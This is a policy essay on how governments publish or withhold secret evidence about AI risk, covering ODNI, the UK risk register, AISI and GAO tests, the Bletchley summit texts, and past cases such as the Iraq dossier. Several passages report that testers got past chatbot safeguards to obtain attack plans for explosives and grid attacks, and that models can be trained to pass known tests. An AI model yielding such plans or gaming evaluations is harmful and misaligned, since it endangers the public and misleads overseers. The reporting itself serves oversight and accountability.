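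At the Senate hearing on the day of publication, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, described a case from the previous August in which extortionists had used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The details match a case that the AI company Anthropic had made public that same month, so the most concrete evidence of AI misuse presented at the hearing seems to have come from a company's disclosure rather than from secret intelligence. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's treatment of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific current operations. Agencies have the most reason to protect those details. In the foreword, ODNI offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting", so members of Congress may have seen a fuller account.

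The British register gives much more exact numbers. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials place each sudden risk in one of five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. They assess deliberate attacks over two years and accidents and natural hazards over five, and they score the harm of a reasonable worst case from minor to catastrophic. Panels of outside experts review the results. The register gives a new pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance, which it counts as high. An intelligence analyst using the probability yardstick would describe most of that range as "highly unlikely". Both descriptions make sense, because planners worry about even a small chance of catastrophe, but a reader who moves between the two kinds of document could easily misjudge the likelihood.

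AI has no place of its own on this scale. The government treats it as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over years, and covers it with 25 others in the *Chronic risks analysis* (UK Government, 2025). When an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister referred to that analysis and to a separate AI risk register in the science department (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Officials must also consider how AI makes sudden events worse. If AI has raised the chance of a cyber-attack, the score for cyber-attacks should include that increase, but readers cannot tell how much of the score is due to AI. Treating AI as a chronic risk suits gradual effects such as job losses better than loss of control, which could be sudden.

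AISI's report contains by far the most evidence. Its staff tested more than 30 systems over two years, normally repeated each task ten times per model, and showed margins of error where applicable. They wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology. The questions were hard even for people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. In another experiment, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure with AI than with the internet alone (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Staff also checked some AI-written procedures in a laboratory.

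These results are a year old and understate what current models can do. They also don't show which model did what, because AISI combined its results and did not compare named companies. For certain kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards on one model as on another released six months earlier. A hospital or school choosing between AI products would like to know which was which. Publishing the names might have made companies less willing to let testers examine their models before release, but there would have been less risk of this if AISI had named only models already on sale.

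### Sources and partners

Protecting sources and methods is the oldest reason for withholding evidence. It is convincing when a judgement concerns people's plans or a laboratory closed to outsiders. Suppose six people in a foreign company know about a new model, and one of them is an informant. Merely stating publicly that the model exists could endanger the informant. The reason also applies to the signs an AI company uses to recognise criminal customers, since criminals who learned them would change their behaviour.

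This argument is much weaker for the abilities of a model that anyone can buy, because testing one puts no informant at risk. Officials may have good reasons to hide the exact test questions or the trick that got past a safeguard, but they rarely need to hide that they ran a test or what the overall result was.

Outsiders find it harder to judge whether material from allies should be withheld. An ally whose secrets are published may share less in future, which could harm work on counter-terrorism as well as AI. But allies can also refuse consent out of habit, and a joint report can include only what the most cautious partner allows. If an ally reports that a public model gives dangerous advice, a government can often have its own testers repeat the work and publish their result. It cannot do this when the ally's report relies on information from inside a foreign laboratory.

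### Dangerous knowledge and the GAO's tests

Some details would be dangerous no matter who discovered them, and the strictest rule covers nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design and the production of their fuel is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The ordinary classification order does not cover information that private citizens create on their own. Lawyers still dispute how far the government could enforce the nuclear rule against private citizens, but the government's own testers have to obey it. If an AI model correctly answered a question about weapon design, the answer could be secret by law, and the company's engineers might not have the clearance to read it. Even grading the answers as right or wrong can reveal secret information, because a grade can confirm which of several public rumours is true.

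No American secrecy law covers biology or chemistry as broadly, and much of the relevant science is in journals. Governments therefore have more discretion about what they publish. AISI used that discretion to release scores while withholding the details of its high-risk tasks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, took a similar approach to its covert tests of four popular products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users in the spring and tried to get help planning attacks. Two of the products supplied plans for attacks with explosives, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques. They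 then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were workable.

GAO disclosed the kinds of attack, the time the plans took, and the failure of the safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), it withheld the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons, and did not reveal which product had received which scenario. Legislators can therefore learn from the report that the safeguards on four leading products failed, with little in it that would help an attacker.

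Without the prompts, outside readers cannot judge how much skill the investigators needed. FedScoop reported that GAO had submitted more than 300 prompts to one company's product, and that the company counted about a third of the responses as harmless and another third as refusals. A novice might have given up. GAO spent less than 12 hours on each product, but acknowledged that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Within a day, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, left out that qualification when she said that a terrorist could walk away with a concrete playbook "in less than 12 hours".

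The public report doesn't match products to results, but someone choosing a product in December would have learned little if it had. Each product received only one scenario, so a ranking would have compared single tests of different tasks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed even the limited comparison that GAO drew. All four companies said that they had improved their products since the spring.

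### Harmless details that add up

The American rule that lets officials classify a compilation of public items has a sensible basis. An analyst who knows a laboratory's electricity use, recent job advertisements and chip purchases may be able to work out what it is building, though none of these facts is sensitive alone. But the argument has no obvious limit. Any detail might allow someone to make such an inference, and officials cannot explain the danger of releasing it without revealing the inference themselves.

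AI changes the argument in two ways. GAO found that the information in its attack plans was not new, but that the products had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. If scattered facts are now that easy to combine, officials have more reason to worry about each fact they publish. But they gain less by keeping their own combination secret, because an adversary with a good model may produce the same one. On balance, the argument is strongest for facts that only the government has, and weak for a summary of published research, which anyone could ask a model to write.

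### Software flaws, trade secrets and test questions

A report that identifies an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers until the maker has issued an update and users have installed it, so there is a strong case for keeping the details secret, but only temporarily. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. This makes careless disclosure more dangerous, but it also means that secrecy protects people for less time, since criminals with similar models can find the same flaw. A government can publish the number and severity of the flaws its testers found and add the details after the repair. If the details never appear, readers have some reason for suspicion, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use in their own spying. Britain and the United States have both published procedures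 for deciding when to keep a flaw secret.

Governments also withhold trade secrets, mainly to protect the companies that own them. American officials who disclose a trade secret without authority can go to prison, and Britain's register allows cuts for commercial confidentiality. AI companies have good reason to hide how they train their models and what an unreleased model can do. If testers leaked such details, companies would stop cooperating, and governments would know less. But a finding that a product on public sale gives dangerous advice is not a trade secret merely because publishing it would hurt sales. The American order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition. A government that cites confidentiality would help readers judge the decision by saying whether the company had asked for the cut.

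Test questions lose their value once they are public. Companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on the questions may score well by recalling the answers. A company could also train its model to pass a known test without making it any safer. This is why AISI wrote its chemistry and biology questions privately, and it is one argument for the classified benchmarks that the United States introduced in 2026. This problem affects AI more than almost any other subject of intelligence. It justifies withholding the questions in current use, but not the number of questions, how human experts scored, or how the testers marked the answers. Testers can also publish a few sample questions, and release a whole set once they have replaced it, unless the questions are themselves dangerous.

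## How do these reports shape international summits?

The British government published its three papers on AI risk a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and its officials meant the main discussion paper to be a resource for delegates. On 1 November 2023, the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the same dangers. The British government did much to set the agenda, but it had done most of this before the papers came out. Very little in the declaration can be traced to Annex B, the paper that drew on secret intelligence.

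### From the British papers to the Bletchley Declaration

Delegates spent the first day in eight roundtable discussions, four on risks and four on what governments, companies and scientists should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries list a few conclusions from each. The table shows how these and the other main texts sorted the risks.

| Text | Date in 2023 | Categories of risk |
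|---|---|---|
| Scope paper for the summit | 25 September | Misuse; loss of control |
| Summit programme | 16 October | Misuse; unpredictable advances; loss of control; integration into society |
| Discussion paper | 25 October | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control |
| Annex B | 25 October | Digital; political; physical |
| Roundtable summaries | 1 November | The same four as in the programme |
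| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Misuse; issues of control |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributed the main risks at the frontier to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". These were the two categories in the scope paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction, which came out a month before the papers. None of the later texts adopted Annex B's division into digital, political and physical risks. But the discussion paper's three headings appear in the same order in Sunak's closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he listed the evidence that the summit had considered.

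Some of the wording is also similar. Annex B warned that AI would help "less-sophisticated threat actors", and the first roundtable summary said the latest systems made it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks, including with biological or chemical weapons. The word "slightly" makes the summary's claim much milder.

The wording of the third roundtable summary is closer to Annex A, a paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) that used no secret sources. The phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" appears in both, and in the summary it refers to the possibility that future AI could pose an existential threat. British officials published both texts, so they may only have reused their own language. The roundtable summaries also did not follow the intelligence analysts' vocabulary. Two of them call developments "very likely", a term that is not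 on the British probability yardstick.

Even the definition of frontier AI predates the summit documents. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body in July 2023, they described frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models and "can perform a wide variety of tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The quoted phrase then appeared in the scope paper, the discussion paper, Annex B and, with "could" for "can", the Declaration. The UK government acknowledged in the scope paper that it had built on definitions from companies and civil society. The phrase therefore probably came from the AI industry, although someone who compared only Annex B and the Declaration might credit it to British intelligence.

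Annex B and the Declaration differ more in their priorities than in their wording. Annex B puts digital risks such as hacking and fraud first. The Declaration describes its signatories as "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions disinformation as a risk that AI might amplify. It does not mention fraud or terrorism, and gives no probabilities. It also raises concerns about losing control of AI, which Annex B does not cover. The programme put crime on the agenda of the fourth roundtable, but the published conclusions from that session do not mention it.

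Annex B and the summit texts agree on two points. Annex B expects technological surprises, and participants in the second roundtable thought it very likely that future systems would keep surprising people. Annex B also raises concerns about how little governments could see, and the signatories called for more transparency from companies. But the summit texts may not have taken these points from Annex B, because the discussion paper covers both, and the UK government had put unpredictable "leaps" in capability on the programme nine days before it published any of the papers.

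The dates don't rule out influence either. Work on at least one of the papers began months before publication, so officials could have used early drafts when they planned the summit. Diplomats normally settle the text of a declaration before leaders arrive, and British negotiators may have brought material from secret assessments to those talks. Outsiders can't check either possibility without the drafts or a record of the negotiations. In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British government described the discussion paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding but did not mention Annex B.

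The omission of hostile states is easier to explain. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank noted that the cybersecurity discussion seemed to cover only non-state actors such as criminals, whereas policymakers in Washington were worried about China. China was at the summit, and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the roundtables. Frank thought an argument between rivals would have been out of place after Britain had worked so hard to include China. The government had already chosen to focus on non-state actors in its scope paper, and Annex B likewise discusses criminals, terrorists and activists but not hostile states. If British intelligence agencies had plenty to report about hostile states and AI, as they presumably did, the public evidence was thinnest on a subject where they had most to add.

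### An open report instead

The summit led to two new sources of evidence. On the second day, leading AI companies and a small group of governments agreed to work together on testing models before release. According to a UK government press release, governments would have a role in testing, particularly for critical harms to national security. China did not attend that day, which Quartz reported was for countries "with shared values". The other source was a scientific report for everyone, which all the countries present, including China, supported. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had commented on the British discussion paper, agreed to lead it.

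Sunak said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. People the UK government consulted before the summit had also wanted a synthesis of evidence from around the world. The AI report's writers have more freedom than the IPCC's, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But AI companies and intelligence agencies decide whether to release much of what they know, whereas climate scientists can take most of their measurements without permission.

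The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared in May 2024, just before the next summit, in Seoul. It described large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as possibilities whose likelihood researchers debated. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. It reported that some contributors thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others thought AI could endanger public safety within a few years. Intelligence assessments usually give one agreed judgement, so their readers learn less about how far the experts differ.

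*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in New Delhi. It dropped subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental damage, and concentrated on risks from the most capable models. It added scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and forecasts from a specialist institute, to give policymakers a clearer idea of the range of possible futures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues had issued shorter updates between the two editions, in October and November 2025, because a yearly review of published research can easily fall behind.

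The rules for the 2026 edition are simple:

- The writers used scientific, technical and economic evidence published before December 2025.
- Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel of government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a full draft.
- The writers decided which comments to accept. The advisers could give only technical feedback and had no veto.
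- The report makes no policy recommendations.

Readers can check whether a reference supports a claim, which they cannot do with Annex B. An asterisk marks references that come from AI companies, which helps a sceptical reader because companies supplied many of the references on some of the most worrying subjects. A chart of how well models perform on tests related to biological and chemical weapons draws entirely on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The report also cites Anthropic's study of its own models, in which AI gave people substantial help with tasks that resemble acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. The companies choose which tests to publish, although they are probably not making these results up.

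The British government is also involved in the report. Its science department commissioned the series, the Crown owns the copyright, and AISI shares the secretariat role with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had the same arrangement. Nothing suggests that officials changed the findings, and the writers had full discretion over the content. But AISI's staff may know of relevant results from their own tests that the writers cannot use.

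### What the open report cannot include

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that important evidence was unavailable. AI developers keep private much of what they know about their models' training data, safety problems and internal test results. Some withhold all results of biological and chemical tests because the subject is sensitive. A consortium of AI companies had paid for a study of how much AI helps novices with biological tasks, but had not reported the results.

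The writers also noted that governments often classify data on chemical and biological risks, especially data about how other states use AI. Independent researchers might break national security law or an international treaty if they ran a realistic experiment on weapons or published the results. They therefore often study harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how far the results apply to weapons.

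The open report can tell readers that this evidence is missing, but not whether it would make the danger look larger or smaller. Annex B presumably does reflect some secret evidence, but readers cannot check how its drafters interpreted it.

### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

Each summit since Bletchley has had an edition of the open report to draw on, but the report did not necessarily govern what leaders decided. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment and public benefit than in catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration, and a British spokesperson said it did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion and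 fair access to computing power. Secret assessments of hackers and foreign laboratories are of little use on those subjects.

The United States also did not nominate an adviser for the 2026 edition of the report. Twenty-nine other countries did, including China, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. American researchers still helped to write the report, and the largest American AI companies commented on it, so the practical loss may be small. But the government that probably has the most secret evidence about AI has no official part in the main international review of the subject.

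The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Each year they must summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report partly to avoid duplicating this work. The two groups differ in scope and in who appoints the experts, but both rely on published research, and neither has a system for receiving secrets.

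### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied what happens when a government has secret information that an international body needs. They call this the disclosure dilemma, in a 2019 article of that name and a 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*. Suppose a government learns from an informant that another country is breaking an international agreement. If it publishes the evidence, the other country may find the informant and hide its activities better. If it says nothing, the violation continues and other governments have no reason to act. A completely open international organisation makes this problem worse, contrary to what many people expect, because anything it receives will soon reach the country that broke the rules.

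Carnegie and Carson propose sharing intelligence with an international organisation that can keep it secret. Its staff compare the intelligence with what they already know and act on it without releasing it to all the member states. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For decades the inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly alongside the sites they had been inspecting. The agency then became more willing to use intelligence from member states and improved how it protected that intelligence.

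Samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite photographs that appeared to show hidden waste sites, and the agency's governing board saw some of them in a closed session in February 1993. The board demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The intelligence did not settle the dispute, but it allowed the agency to confront North Korea with more evidence than its inspectors could have found alone.

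To go beyond a single case, Carnegie and Carson collected data on when states gave intelligence to the agency and examined every known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that states shared more once the agency could protect secrets better, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first finding follows closely from their theory. The second is harder to interpret because, in the same years, the Cold War ended, inspectors gained new powers and Iraq caused considerable alarm, any of which could have discouraged secret programmes.

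They also warn that states with large intelligence services gain influence over the organisation, because those states choose which violations to report to it. An agency that protects its sources must also ask everyone else to trust conclusions they cannot fully check, which is the same difficulty readers have with Annex B.

### Could the remedy work for AI?

A comparable body for AI might help with the imbalance between states. Most of the governments at these summits cannot test a frontier model thoroughly, let alone investigate a foreign laboratory. If American officials told a summit that secret tests had revealed a serious danger, delegates from Chile or Kenya could only decide whether to believe them. If many governments trusted the body's technical staff, those staff could examine the evidence in private and say publicly how strong they thought it was.

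Such staff could also reject bad evidence. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and its director told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. A government that expects competent outsiders to examine its intelligence has more reason to check it first.

In several ways, though, AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson's theory is about violations of rules, and AI has few international rules to violate. The Bletchley signatories promised to cooperate and to identify risks, but accepted no binding limits on what anyone may build. Nuclear inspectors can visit a site and take samples, but no international inspector has the right to enter an AI laboratory, so a body that received a tip about an unreleased model often could not check it.

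The rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle, mainly because the most important secrets about AI would often concern American and Chinese laboratories. Each government would gladly share evidence about the other's laboratories but would be reluctant to admit anything about its own. The presence of both countries at the same meetings matters less. The United States has shared intelligence with the IAEA's staff even though China sits on the agency's board, but that intelligence has mostly concerned countries such as Iraq, North Korea and Iran, which the established nuclear powers had some common interest in restraining.

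The International AI Safety Report could not become this body in its present form. Advisers nominated by 29 governments read its drafts, so any secret in a draft would reach Beijing as well as London. Its writers could set up a small confidential group, but then they would have to publish conclusions without references and would lose their main advantage over intelligence analysts.

Secret evidence about AI is in one respect easier to check than secret evidence about nuclear weapons. If the evidence concerns a model on public sale, a government can tell the international body which ability to test, and the body's staff can run the test themselves, though they would have to keep any dangerous answers confidential. Confidential sharing is therefore most necessary for evidence about unreleased models and people's intentions, which outsiders cannot test.

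The remedy may also suit companies, which have commercial secrets to protect. In their book, Carnegie and Carson extend the argument to trade and investment disputes, where firms are more willing to share sensitive information with bodies that will not pass it to competitors. AISI already works somewhat like this within one country, since companies let its staff examine models in confidence. But that access depends on the companies' consent, and AISI has since lost access to one American model.

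Sensitive results are probably most realistically shared within a small group of friendly governments. Britain, the United States and eight other members, including Kenya and Singapore, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and have run tests together. They could agree on rules for sharing sensitive results more easily than a UN body could. China is not a member, which makes the others more willing to share. But if the network announced that its private tests had found a serious danger in a Chinese model, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it until they could see the tests.

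## What happened when governments published secret assessments in the past?

Governments published text based on secret assessments long before Annex B. In three cases, enough has since come out to compare the public text with the secret one, or with events. In 2002, Britain and the United States published assessments of Iraq's weapons. In the winter of 2021–22, they released intelligence on Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. In January 2026, Britain published an assessment of the harm it would face if ecosystems such as the Amazon rainforest collapsed. The ecosystem assessment is the closest parallel to a warning about AI, because its analysts judged a slow, global risk and relied heavily on published science.

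### The British dossier on Iraq

On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes to support its case for action against Saddam Hussein. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, oversaw the drafting. Britain joined the American-led invasion the following March. Inspectors then searched Iraq for more than a year, found no stockpiles, and concluded that the country had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

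The committee's secret papers contained much more doubt than the dossier. Shortly before the dossier was published, committee members wrote that they had "little intelligence" on how Iraq would use chemical and biological weapons and knew little about its work on them since late 1998. Salon (2004) reported that readers of the dossier were told only that intelligence "rarely offers a complete account of activities" and that the intelligence added significantly to what was already public.

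The dossier was less cautious than the secret assessments partly because it had a different purpose. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004 and pointed out that the committee had written its assessment of 9 September for military planners. Planners have to prepare for weapons that an enemy may not have, and they lose little if an attack never comes, so the committee made what Butler called "precautionary judgements". The dossier shortened these, ran points together and dropped the caveats, although MPs deciding whether to support a war needed to know how likely it was that the weapons existed.

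The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them. It came from a single report by MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, whose informant was repeating what someone else had said. Scarlett later told an inquiry that the claim referred to battlefield munitions such as mortar shells. The drafters did not tell readers this, and some newspapers concluded that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus at 45 minutes' notice. The main text of one draft said that Iraqi forces "may be able" to deploy the weapons in that time. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out that this was weaker than the summary, and the drafters changed it to "are able". According to PBS (2004), Butler concluded that the claim was unclear and should not have appeared in that form.

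Brian Jones, who led the government's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons specialists in defence intelligence, also objected in writing before publication. He thought the evidence did not support such firm language about chemical weapons production, and his staff wanted the words "intelligence suggests" in front of the 45-minute claim. His superiors overruled him, partly because of a new MI6 report that was too secret for him to read. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Butler thought the specialists should have seen it. Secrecy had kept the evidence from the officials best able to find the mistake, as well as from the public.

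Butler did not accuse anyone of lying. According to his statement, published by the Acronym Institute, the dossier had gone to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them, and any blame was collective. But he called the missing warnings a "serious weakness" (RFE/RL, 2004). He also criticised the decision to publish in the committee's name. Readers who could not examine the evidence had relied on the committee's reputation, and its authority meant that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear", as The Independent quoted him. Publishing in the committee's name also drew its chairman into a political argument.

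Individuals faced only slight consequences. Scarlett went on to run MI6 with Butler's support, although Butler recommended that future chairs of the committee be "demonstrably beyond influence". The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a paper on implementing Butler's findings, records that Blair fully accepted them the day they came out. The reforms that followed included creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

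A longer inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, reported in 2016 and was blunter. Blair had written in his foreword that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that it had not, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. An article for Index on Censorship had already argued, based on a remark Chilcot made during the hearings, that Butler's committee had watered down its findings on this point. Chilcot agreed with Butler that it was a mistake to combine an intelligence assessment with the argument for a policy, and added that the affair had damaged public trust in government statements, especially those based on intelligence that outsiders cannot verify.

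### The American estimate and the white paper

The United States wrote a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in about three weeks and published a white paper on the same subject on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted to authorise war. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can see almost line by line what changed.

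| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | The analysts had "little specific information" | No such admission |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that they were mainly for spreading biological agents | "Most analysts" believed they probably were |
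| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department doubted that they were for enriching uranium | Unnamed specialists disagreed |
| Biological attack on the United States | Not in the matching judgement | A possibility |

The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the committee's staff asked officials why phrases such as "we judge" had been removed. Without these short phrases, a reader could not tell an analyst's inference from an established fact. The senators concluded that the white paper had "misrepresented" the agencies' judgements to the public, according to an article in the archive of the Global Policy Forum.

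The treatment of dissent was at least as misleading. The doubters included the people who knew most about the equipment. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges, and the Air Force knew a great deal about drones. A reader who learned only that "some" specialists disagreed would have assumed they were the few dissenters found in any large organisation. Officials could have named the departments without endangering any informants.

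Putting the caveats back would have made the white paper more honest, but its main conclusions would still have been wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the Senate committee's finding that the key judgements of the secret estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. Analysts drew conclusions that were too strong from poor evidence, and editors then removed many of the signs that the evidence was poor. Demanding the full text of a secret assessment can at best correct the editing, because the analysts' errors are in the full text too.

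### The warnings about Ukraine

Twenty years later the same two governments used intelligence in public again and were right. In early December 2021 American officials gave journalists satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning to attack Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a former Ukrainian MP whom Moscow was considering as head of a puppet government. In February American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses, as a pretext for war. *Open Secrets*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, calls the releases remarkably detailed and the strategy new.

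The details were mostly about what Russia was doing and rarely about how the two governments knew. When an Associated Press reporter asked for evidence of the fake film, the State Department's spokesman replied, in effect, that the declassified statement was the evidence. The political scientist Joshua Rovner inferred from the releases that American agencies had unusually good access to Russian communications, and that much of what they learned never became public. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) also credits secret briefings within NATO with helping to persuade doubtful allies. The United States therefore published its conclusions but shared more of the evidence in private.

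French and German officials remained doubtful until almost the last moment. They could see the troops as well as anyone, since an article in War on the Rocks noted that commercial satellites let outsiders follow Russian movements in near real time. The disagreement was over what the troops were for. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that his country's intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. This argument was sensible, and it was correct about the cost. According to Dylan and Maguire's *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, other people doubted the accurate warnings because they remembered Iraq and the misleading dossier of two decades earlier.

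Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, less than three months after the first detailed release and weeks after most of the others. The invasion confirmed the main warning, but not every claim. The fake film never appeared. The announcement may have made it useless, or the intelligence may have been wrong, and outsiders have no good way to tell. Any warning that leads people to prevent the danger has this problem. American officials had also feared that Kyiv might fall within days. They were right about Russia's intentions but badly overestimated how well its army would fight, so being right on one question does not make a government reliable on every related one.

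The benefits of disclosure are harder to measure than its accuracy. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thought selected releases had helped keep NATO united, and CISAC credits them with speeding up sanctions. The releases did not prevent the war in Ukraine. Rovner pointed out that President Biden distrusted Vladimir Putin before the releases, so the intelligence fit what the White House already believed. He thought a better test would come when public intelligence contradicted a government's expectations.

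### The ecosystem assessment of 2026

The British assessment of ecosystem collapse came close to being such a test, because the government apparently did not want to publish it. Officials had planned a launch for October 2025. *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026), a briefing for MPs, cites a report in *The Times* that the prime minister's office vetoed publication at the last minute because the text was too negative. Ruth Chambers, a senior fellow at the think tank Green Alliance, then requested the document under freedom-of-information law, but the government refused on grounds of national security. Chambers asked for a review, and on 20 January 2026, the deadline, officials replied that they had just published the assessment online.

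Chambers noted in Green Alliance's *The national security assessment on ecosystem collapse is a government wake-up call* (2026) that publishing the assessment let the government avoid defending its earlier refusal. If the published text was the one Chambers had requested, it is hard to see how releasing it could have threatened national security in the autumn but not in January. Otherwise, the government had still not released what Chambers asked for.

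Chambers also had the advantage of asking about the environment. British law gives people a stronger right to environmental information than to most other kinds, and public authorities must weigh even a national security objection to releasing it against the public interest. Someone who asked for a secret assessment of AI would usually have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which fully exempts anything the intelligence agencies supplied.

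Ministers will not say who wrote the assessment. The environment department, DEFRA, published it under the name of the whole government. The Cabinet Office, where the Joint Intelligence Committee sits, told MPs that it was a DEFRA publication and declined to send anyone to discuss it. Mary Creagh, the nature minister, told a hearing in July that it belonged to no single department (Environmental Audit Committee, *National security assessment and COP-17*, 2026). The BBC (*Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns*) and The Guardian (*Biodiversity collapse threatens UK security, intelligence chiefs warn*) both reported that they understood the Joint Intelligence Committee to be behind it. They are very probably right, since the text describes itself as an intelligence assessment and uses the committee's vocabulary. Creagh also thought that the work predated the Labour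 government, which took office in July 2024. It may have begun before then, but the published text cites a source from 2025.

The published text contains far more evidence than Annex B. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) gives a confidence rating for each of its seven key judgements and lists 26 scientific references. It also explains how the six regions that matter most to Britain were chosen, a process that involved workshops with 81 experts. Readers can check five sources for the claim that clearing 20 to 25 per cent of the Amazon, in combination with rising temperatures and fires, is "likely" to make it collapse.

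A careful reader can also find mistakes in the assessment. Its first page states as a key judgement, with high confidence, that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. An important condition, "if current rates of biodiversity loss continue", appears only several pages later, so anyone who stopped at the first page would have missed it. The assessment also gives low confidence to the judgement that coral reefs in South East Asia may start to collapse from 2030, but "medium" confidence to the same forecast in a list of regions. These are smaller versions of the faults in the Iraq papers, but the public could find them without waiting for an inquiry.

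The assessment also describes a "reasonable worst case", which is a planning tool, in the probability terms of a forecast, and the two don't fit together easily. It calls collapse a "realistic possibility", which means 40 to 50 per cent, but it is unclear whether that is the chance in the real world or the chance if things go badly. Baroness Hayman, a DEFRA minister, told the House of Lords that the document was not a prediction. Yet its first judgement is that the threats are "highly likely" to continue to 2050 and beyond, which most people would call a prediction. Butler had described a similar confusion from 2002, when a precaution meant for planners reached the public as a statement about the world.

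### The version that MPs could not see

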